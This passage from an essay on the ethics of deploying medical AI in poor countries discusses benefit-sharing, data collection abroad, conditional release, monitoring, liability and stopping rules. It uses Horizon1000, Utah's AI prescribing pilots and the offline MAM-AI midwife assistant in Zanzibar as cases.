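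London's example of a good project is research on a vaginal gel to protect women from HIV. Condoms already worked, but many women could not get their partners to use them, so the gel would have met a need that existing methods did not. Surfaxin fails the test because hospitals could have treated the same babies with drugs already on sale.

The Havrix trial is a doubtful case because hepatitis A was a minor problem for most Thai children. On London's view, free vaccines and equipment would not make up for studying the wrong disease. A defender could reply that when sanitation improves, fewer children catch the virus and more people reach adulthood without immunity, so a country growing richer might need the vaccine later.

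The main objection is that London makes individual projects responsible for fixing too much. Wendler and Shah imagine a sponsor that supplies a life-saving drug free in the two poor countries that hosted its trial and does nothing for others that are just as poor. If people in rich countries have a duty to relieve poverty, they presumably owe it to all of these countries, and a sponsor might do more good by giving to a charity. London's test can also rule out a project that would have left people better off, as the Surfaxin trial might have.

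London answers that trials designed for rich patients are a very inefficient way to help poor ones. That argument is persuasive for a funder who can choose where its money goes, but less useful to a health official who has received one offer and cannot control what the sponsor would do instead.

### Limits on the terms or independent oversight

One way to help a side that bargains from weakness is to make it stronger, as trade unions do for workers, but Millum thinks, in *The ethics of transactions in an unjust world*, that this is often impractical in research. A foreign scientist who gave up funding and connections to become the equal of a local colleague would also be less useful to that colleague. Sometimes, though, the weaker side has something that others need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO's surveillance network because it expected its people would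 not get the resulting vaccine in a pandemic.

Policymakers can protect a weak bargainer by limiting the terms anyone may offer, or by having an independent body judge each offer. To limit the terms, a country might require every project to address a local health need and leave its product available. Wendler and Shah discuss Millum's argument that such a rule is easier to apply than judging each offer, because ethics committees already assess the value of a study but have no expertise in what a school is worth to a village. The rule would forbid a trial of hepatitis A vaccine in rural Tanzania if the community's only reward were a clinic and a school.

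That example also shows how crude a limit can be, since the villagers might want the clinic and school more than any vaccine. An independent committee could approve that deal and still refuse the toothbrushes. But it would need to know how to value such packages and be independent enough to refuse a sponsor the government wants to please.

The better method therefore depends on the place. A health ministry without competent reviewers would do better to start with fixed minimum terms and add exceptions once it has such reviewers.

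### What an AI developer gains and could return

A company that releases an AI system in a poor region may gain a lot even if nobody there pays for it. The table lists some likely gains alongside what the company could give in return, and how each return could fall short.

| What the developer may gain | What it could return | How this can disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data that improve the product | Local-language testing, and data that local developers may use | The data expose patients, or nobody local can afford to use them |
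| Evidence for regulators elsewhere | Lasting access at a known price | The price rises once the pilot ends |
| A head start over competitors | Trained staff, and records that other systems can read | Staff learn to use only one company's product |
| A better reputation | Independent results, published whatever they show | The publicity comes long before the results |
| Sales in richer countries | A share of revenue | The share covers only local sales |

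The price after a pilot matters most when the pilot itself is free. The model behind AI Consult costs about $16,000 a year at Penda. If a ministry had reorganised similar clinics around a free tool and the developer then asked for ten times that amount, the clinics would have to find $160,000 a year or retrain their staff to work without the tool. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* raises a related worry about access that relies too heavily on the United States or China. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, whereas a vaccine keeps working after its maker leaves.

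The value of a revenue share depends on which market it covers. The hypothetical firm that tried out its health assistant in a poor region expected a profit of $20 million in a rich country. One per cent of that profit is $200,000, enough to pay for the nurse review the firm left out. One per cent of its revenue in the poor region would be nothing, because the assistant was free there.

The return can go to people other than those who supplied the data. Millum argues that benefits to others can count if those people and the contributors regularly do things for each other, or if the contributors identify with their interests. A better Hausa chatbot for other families in Kano could therefore repay the parents whose questions improved it, but a better English chatbot for families in Chicago could not.

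### Horizon1000

Horizon1000, a large programme now under way, raises the same questions. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced it in January 2026, aiming to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. Fortune (2026) describes a joint commitment of $50 million in funding, technology and technical support. The programme starts in Rwanda and will later extend to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare Problems*.

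*Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that OpenAI provides the technology and expertise, while the Gates Foundation coordinates the work with African governments. The tools are meant to help staff with transcription, triage, appointments and similar tasks.

The $50 million comes to $50,000 per clinic, but it includes technology and support as well as cash, so its real value depends partly on how OpenAI prices its own products. Healthcare Digital's *Why Bill Gates & OpenAI Invest in AI Healthcare in Africa* describes the partners as "aiming to commit" the sum, which is weaker than a commitment. At Penda, running the model costs about $1,000 per clinic a year, and three years at that rate would use only 6% of the $50,000. If most of the rest pays for internet connections, better records and staff training, the clinics will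 have something useful even if they later drop the model, but they will have much less if it is mostly software at list price.

OpenAI stands to gain evidence from working clinics, an early place in several national health systems, and favourable publicity. Its agreements with each government determine whether it may also use patients' data. Rwanda and the other countries contribute clinics and staff time, and their patients bear most of the risk if the tools give bad advice.

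These governments are bargaining from a weak position. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly six million health workers, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates $50m AI healthcare initiative*. Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the launch also came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. But the programme needs 1,000 clinics, and its backers have named only four countries. If those four agreed on common terms for prices and data, the partners could not easily play them off against each other.

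At the launch, Rwanda was about to start testing the tools in more than 50 clinics, around 5% of the 1,000 targeted. Both figures were plans, so they do not show how many clinics have since received a tool or whether patients are healthier. On London's view, the best measure of success would be whether the clinics could treat people better even if OpenAI left.

### Collecting health data abroad

A developer can also take data from a poor country and never bring a product there. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues argue that strict European rules may encourage this. Medical AI needs large amounts of health data, but European hospitals store theirs in incompatible formats and often charge a lot for access. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also forbids the use of health data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A developer that cannot get enough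 data in Europe has a reason to look in African countries with weaker laws or little enforcement. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues call this "AI ethics dumping", by analogy with companies moving drug trials abroad.

European law has some gaps. The AI Act sets standards for the quality of the data behind high-risk systems, but does not require that patients in other countries agreed to share their data or got anything in return. European device rules apply the Declaration of Helsinki to clinical investigations, but not to data a company gathers through a health app.

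However, they overstate the gap in the GDPR when they say that a developer based in the EU can train a model on data from people elsewhere without following that law. The GDPR covers the activities of a company's EU offices regardless of where the people live or where the processing takes place, so it binds a Berlin firm that trains a model on Kenyan records. The gap is real for a company with no EU office that collects data in Kenya and later sells the finished product in Europe.

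The claim that European rules push data collection abroad is mostly inference, but the evidence about drug trials is stronger. AstraZeneca, for example, ran placebo trials of its antipsychotic Seroquel almost entirely in poorer countries because European and American rules were strict. Between 2005 and 2011, 27.8% of the trials behind applications for EU approval took place outside Europe and North America, though that figure does not show why companies ran trials there.

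For AI, van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite research showing that companies collect personal data in Africa on a large scale. One of their examples is Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave users in more than 20 African countries free access to selected websites. They say it launched there in 2016, two years before the GDPR took effect, and they accept that such projects may not result directly from EU rules. They also say that secret agreements make it hard to trace how companies use health data from poorer countries. They do not compare where developers collected health data before and after the GDPR. A useful test would be whether European developers turned to Africa more than American developers did, since the US has no equivalent law.

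The main remedy van Kolfschooten and colleagues propose does not depend on that causal claim. Since 2004, a company that wants EU approval for a medicine has had to state that its trials abroad met European ethical requirements. The EU could similarly refuse to admit an AI system unless its developer had collected the data ethically, wherever the patients lived. They also suggest a system like the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement under which users of a country's plant and animal genetic material need prior consent and must share the benefits. They caution that people must be able to use those benefits, since free access to an algorithm is worth little to a clinic without computers.

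A rule that only discouraged developers from collecting African data could do harm, because small models need more training material in languages such as Hausa. Hausa speakers may lose more if nobody collects their data than if a developer collects it with their consent and gives them a working model.

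## Setting conditions for release and withdrawal

When a developer offers fair terms but has little evidence that its system works, an approver can grant conditional release instead of fully accepting or refusing the system. Some people can then use it for a fixed time and a set purpose, and permission continues only if the results are good. Early access programmes in medicine are similar. Through them, patients who have run out of treatments can get an experimental drug before regulators approve it.

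### Early access as a model

*Is Digital Healthcare Better Than None?* (Ferlito and Mertes, 2026) compares these programmes with digital health tools in low-income countries. In both cases, vulnerable people with few alternatives accept an uncertain product, usually from a private company. But patients in the drug programmes have more protection. The drug has normally passed initial safety trials and an early test of whether it works, a doctor supervises the treatment, and the patient knows that it is experimental. Many digital tools reach poor countries without clinical testing, and companies market them as finished products.

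Ferlito and Mertes think it would be unjust to keep useful tools from people until the safeguards are perfect. They also reject lenient rules, because governments may come to see a second-rate service as good enough for the poor and stop investing in clinics. They propose tiered approval, in which a regulator would approve a tool on preliminary evidence and the approval would last only while the developer kept evaluating the tool, watched for harm, and improved or replaced it if it fell short. They do not specify what evidence should move a tool from one tier to the next, so an approver has to decide that.

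Their worry that temporary measures become permanent draws on examples from Uganda and Malawi. Telemedicine spread quickly in Uganda during the COVID-19 pandemic, but patients seldom learned about its limits or how companies protected their data. Many digital tools from that period became routine. In Malawi, a telephone hotline called Chipatala Cha Pa Foni (Health Centre by Phone) began as a donor-driven pilot, expanded during the pandemic, and later became part of the national health system.

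The hotline does not clearly support the worry, since a pilot that works ought to become permanent. Permanence is a problem only if callers get worse care than the country could otherwise provide. Uganda and Malawi have also had the opposite problem. Uganda imposed a moratorium in 2012 after donors had backed many small, uncoordinated projects, and a review of Malawi's mobile health projects from 2010 to 2017 found that most never grew beyond a pilot. Projects can therefore survive without proof that they help, or disappear before anyone has learned whether they did.

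### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Ferlito and Mertes offer the comparison with early access to prompt discussion, and acknowledge that early access usually concerns life and death while most digital tools do not. A patient who is dying after every treatment has failed has little to lose, but most children with a fever would recover anyway, so a wrong dose could badly hurt a child who needed no treatment.

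The early access patient has no alternative because no better treatment exists, whereas a parent in a poor district often lacks care that people in the capital get routinely. An approver should therefore ask why the parent cannot have that care too, and what would eventually replace the weaker tool.

A doctor usually requests an experimental drug for one patient, whereas thousands of people can download a chatbot app without seeing a doctor. A drug's ingredients stay the same, but a developer can change the model behind a chatbot overnight, which makes earlier tests out of date. Early access to a drug normally ends when trials show whether it works. If nobody is running a trial of the chatbot, its users may never find out whether it works.

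In one respect, AI is easier to release conditionally than a drug. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every answer and switch the model off within minutes, while a drug company has to recall its product from pharmacies and homes.

### A narrow task and a qualified person

An approver should first limit what the system may do. Testers can check a tool that helps nurses treat childhood coughs against a few hundred realistic cases, but they cannot do the same for every possible health question. The limit fails if a nurse asks the tool about something else, such as an old man's chest pain, and it answers, because nobody has tested it on such questions. The developer should make the tool refer these questions to a person, and should count how often they arise.

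A qualified person also has to be in charge and able to overrule the system. This safeguard typically fails because the reviewer approves everything. In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, Xu (2026) considers review meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time, information and competence to disagree, and does not accept nearly every recommendation. Xu suggests that when clinicians accept more than 95% of a system's recommendations, regulators should investigate whether the system is effectively acting alone.

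That threshold is a useful warning, but clinicians would also accept nearly all of an excellent system's advice. A more direct test is to add known mistakes to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If nobody in a district can pass this test, the approver should narrow the task until someone there can.

### Testing and disclosure

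The developer should test exactly what people will use, in the language they will use. The tests should cover the model version, the developer's instructions to it and any documents it searches. The Hausa study showed that a good score in English can be a poor guide to performance in another language. Failures are also easy to miss if the system changes after passing its tests, for example because the developer adds a translation feature or switches to a cheaper model. The approver can prevent this by making permission lapse whenever the model or the language changes, until somebody repeats the tests.

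Users should also learn what the tests found and what nobody has tested. Disclosure fails when a notice protects only the company. According to a legal review that Ferlito and Mertes cite, digital health providers in Uganda often use broad disclaimers to shift responsibility onto users. An approver can check a notice cheaply by reading it to 20 people and then asking them what they should not use the tool for. If most of them cannot answer, the developer needs to rewrite the notice.

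### Monitoring

Somebody has to look for harm, because a month without complaints may only mean that users did not know where to complain. For a chatbot, looking for harm means reading a random sample of conversations, phoning users who described dangerous symptoms, and checking whether people who were advised to stay at home later reached hospital.

Reviewing messages takes a lot of staff time. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, studied eight AI projects in seven countries and found that people mattered more than technical expertise in making them safe and effective. The largest of the health projects, PROMPTS, serves about 350,000 women in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria and handles about 1.1 million text messages a month. At one minute per message, reading a tenth of them would take about 11 full-time staff.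 Reading one in a hundred would take just over one full-time person. That would be enough to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but it would miss 99% of individual mistakes. A project this large therefore also needs a way to pick out the messages most likely to involve danger.

Monitoring can discourage people from using a system. HIV patients in Malawi told researchers they feared that digital records would reveal their status, so reviewers should see conversations without names wherever possible.

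Countries with small regulators could share the work. HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, is building a network of regulators that includes Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil. The regulators are developing a system to warn each other when a health AI tool causes harm after release, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. Zambia could then withdraw a tool that failed in Brazil before it harmed Zambian patients.

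### Who pays for harm

An organisation with enough money should agree in writing, before release, to compensate people the system harms. Ferlito and Mertes describe what happens without such an agreement in Malawi, where charities, donors, companies and the government share responsibility for digital health so loosely that an injured patient can hardly get a remedy from any of them.

Xu proposes basing liability on how independently an AI system acts. If the system only summarises records or drafts letters, the hospital or clinic would be mainly responsible for its mistakes. If it recommends a treatment and a clinician decides, the clinician and the developer would share responsibility. If it acts without meaningful review, the patient could claim compensation from the developer without proving negligence, since the proof might be in technical records that patients cannot get. The developer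 could then recover part of the money from anyone else at fault. Nobody has tried this, and Xu warns that copying rich countries' liability rules could keep useful tools out of poor countries and shut out local developers.

The cost of liability depends on how often the system does harm. If one consultation in 10,000 causes a serious injury and fair compensation is $5,000, liability costs 50 cents per consultation, which could double the price of a supervised service. At one injury in 100,000, it costs 5 cents. A developer who says it cannot afford liability either expects frequent harm or does not know how much to expect. Without liability, the few families affected bear the whole cost of the injuries.

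Some patients whose illness a tool misses would have gone without care anyway, and a developer that had to compensate all of them might leave, which would hurt the people it was helping. A reasonable compromise is to compensate only patients whom the tool made worse off, such as someone who was about to go to hospital until a chatbot advised against it. A local fund could settle small claims of this kind without a lawsuit.

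### A stopping rule and an end date

The approver should decide in advance how much harm is too much, because people who have put money and reputation into a system will find reasons to continue. Suppose the approver will tolerate one serious harm per 1,000 patients and counts the serious harms among the first 1,000. The table shows the chance of pausing the release under four rules.

| Pause after | If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the true rate is 1 in 200 |
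|---|---|---|
| 1 serious harm | 63% | 99% |
| 2 serious harms | 26% | 96% |
| 3 serious harms | 8% | 88% |
| 4 serious harms | 2% | 74% |

Pausing after the first harm would usually interrupt a system that meets the standard. Waiting for the fourth harm would leave about a one in four chance of continuing with a system that does five times the tolerable harm. The approver should pause the system earlier where patients can see a nurse instead, and later where they would have no other care.

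A stopping rule is useless if nobody can carry it out. A health ministry that has already closed its nurses' telephone line will hesitate to withdraw the chatbot that replaced it, even if the chatbot performs badly. The ministry should therefore keep the telephone line running until the trial ends.

Finally, permission should expire on a fixed date unless the developer has shown good results. This can fail if officials renew it automatically, as Ferlito and Mertes fear, or if a donor's grant runs out on the same day and a useful tool disappears. If the results are due several months before the end date, the ministry has time to find money for a tool that works or replace one that does not.

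### Prescribing for acne in Utah

Wealthy places also release medical AI in stages. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

In autumn 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the limits. The patients are adults without severe acne, and the system can choose only from approved treatments that are applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. The second stage covers 500 patients, and in it the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After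 that, physicians check a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Nolla's chief executive defends the pilot by saying that AI matters most for people who would otherwise go without care, which is much the same argument others make for releases in poor countries. The pilot meets several of the conditions above, but its legal basis is uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state cannot waive.

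An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, uses AI to renew prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Doctronic must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026). Despite these safeguards, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter in April 2026 urging the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctors in a country without an independent board may have no comparable way to make officials respond.

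Utah's rules for its acne system are a useful comparison. A chatbot that advises the parents of sick babies can do far more damage than an acne cream. If it has fewer checks than the acne system, the approver is accepting weaker evidence when poor children's lives are at stake than Utah accepts for treating rich adults' acne. A poor district could reasonably move through the stages faster than Utah, where most people with acne can safely wait for an appointment, but it would still need to complete them.

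### What 500 patients can prove

Suppose a system seriously harms a proportion *p* of its patients. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which also gave the limit on serious harm at Penda. If none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is about 0.6%.

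In the second stage of the Utah pilot, the AI prescribes alone for 500 patients, so a clean record among them would put the limit at 0.6%. The first 100 patients don't test this, because a physician approves their prescriptions in advance, but they are more useful for estimating how often the physician has to change a prescription. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases, so the physician might change up to four of the 100 prescriptions. That level of agreement would also set off Xu's 95% alarm, even if every reviewer had been careful.

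The rule also assumes that the first patients resemble later ones. The acne system works partly from photographs of faces, so if few early patients have dark skin, a clean record is poor evidence that the system is safe for later patients who do.

For a system that detects emergencies, the total number of patients can be a misleading measure of how thoroughly it has been tested. If one patient in 50 needs urgent referral, 500 consultations will include only about ten emergencies. Even if the system catches all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26% of emergencies by the exact formula. Showing that it misses no more than about 3% would require it to catch 100 out of 100, which would take about 5,000 consultations. A developer can get an initial estimate much sooner by testing the system on several hundred written emergency cases before release.

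### An offline assistant for midwives in Zanzibar

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that answers medical questions from nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, Tanzania. The tool works entirely offline. A nurse types a question into an Android device, and the software finds the three most relevant passages in a library of 87 guidelines and similar documents. A small model, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, then writes an answer that cites those passages.

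Ren had to choose between two models small enough for the device and tested both on 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses. An AI model graded the answers against facts that physicians had listed. The table also includes Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model that needs a server. All three received the same instructions.

| Result | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 3n E4B | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts included | 28% | 35% | 42% |
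| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| Dangerous answers | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Gemma 3n was more informative, but it made some dangerous mistakes. It suggested ceftriaxone for a newborn with jaundice, who should not be given that drug, and recommended a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Only one of Gemma 4's answers was graded as dangerous, probably in error, since it gave standard first aid advice for choking. In another test, Ren gave each model the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions. Gemma 4 contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims in 3.3% of its answers, compared with 6.5% for Gemma 3n.

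Ren chose Gemma 4, putting faithfulness to the sources ahead of capability. That is sensible for a nurse who works alone. The nurse may respond to a vague answer by asking a colleague or checking a book, but may give a patient the wrong dose if the model states it confidently.

However, a faithful answer can still be a poor one. Nearly one in six answers was potentially harmful, although Ren's category includes mistakes that a nurse would often catch. The answers also depend heavily on which passages the software finds. For a pregnant woman with "severe nausea", MAM-AI named several suitable drugs. When the question used the medical term for her condition, hyperemesis gravidarum, it found less useful passages and recommended an "antiemetic" without naming one.

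The choice between faithfulness and capability arises only because the model has to fit on the device. In a further test, models of around 30 billion parameters, which need a server, gave fuller answers than Gemma 4 and gave harmful answers about half as often. In clinics with a reliable connection, one of these larger models is probably the attainable alternative to compare an on-device model against.

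Ren openly acknowledges MAM-AI's gaps. No nurse has used it in real care, because a funding delay prevented the planned field test. No clinician has checked its answers, because AI models did all the grading. It works only in English, although its users will work in a Swahili-speaking place. Ren rightly withdrew an earlier version with Swahili because nobody had evaluated it. In AFRIGUARD's tests, the same model was much less safe in African languages than in English.

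### MAM-AI against the conditions

| Condition | Present position | What is needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Meant for maternal and newborn care, but must never decline a clinical question | It hands other questions to a person |
| Qualified person | Nurses, many without full midwifery training | Nurses notice its wrong answers |
| Language and version | Ren tested the exact version, in English | The same tests in Swahili |
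| Disclosure | Answers cite their sources | Nurses know what nobody has checked |
| Monitoring | No question leaves the device | A supervisor can read a sample of questions and answers |
| Party that pays | No operator yet | An operator accepts liability in writing |
| Stopping rule and end date | Installed copies keep working offline | The app locks on a set date unless the operator renews it |

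On this evidence, Zanzibar's clinics should not yet use MAM-AI to treat patients. The gap that would take the least work to close is the lack of clinical checking. The 312 answers contained no confirmed dangerous error, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000, clinicians would need to read about 3,000 answers and find none dangerous, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per answer.

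Researchers should then compare nurses who use MAM-AI with nurses who have the best alternative Zanzibar could provide. Ren mentions an obvious candidate, the Safe Delivery App, which offers birth attendants fixed text, animations and videos offline. In a randomised trial in Ethiopia, the app more than doubled attendants' skills in managing heavy bleeding after birth. MAM-AI can answer questions that a fixed library does not cover, but nobody knows whether that makes nurses better at their work.

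The comparison should also record whether nurses open the citations. Ren kept the guideline passages mainly so that nurses could check the answers, but Gemma 4 included fewer of the key facts with the passages (28%) than without them (33%). If nurses never open the citations, the passages make MAM-AI somewhat less accurate without serving their main purpose.

If those results are good, a few clinics could start using it while an experienced midwife reviews the answers. The first stage should exclude emergencies because MAM-AI responds slowly. It took a median of about 43 seconds to answer on an expensive tablet, and it will be slower on the cheaper devices clinics are likely to have. A printed checklist on the wall would be quicker when a woman is bleeding heavily.

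Withdrawing the app would be harder than in Utah, because no company can switch off copies that run offline. An expiry date in the app would help, but Ren has published the code, so anyone can build a version without one. The health ministry can decide which version its clinics install and tell staff when to stop using it, but it cannot control what nurses keep on their own phones.
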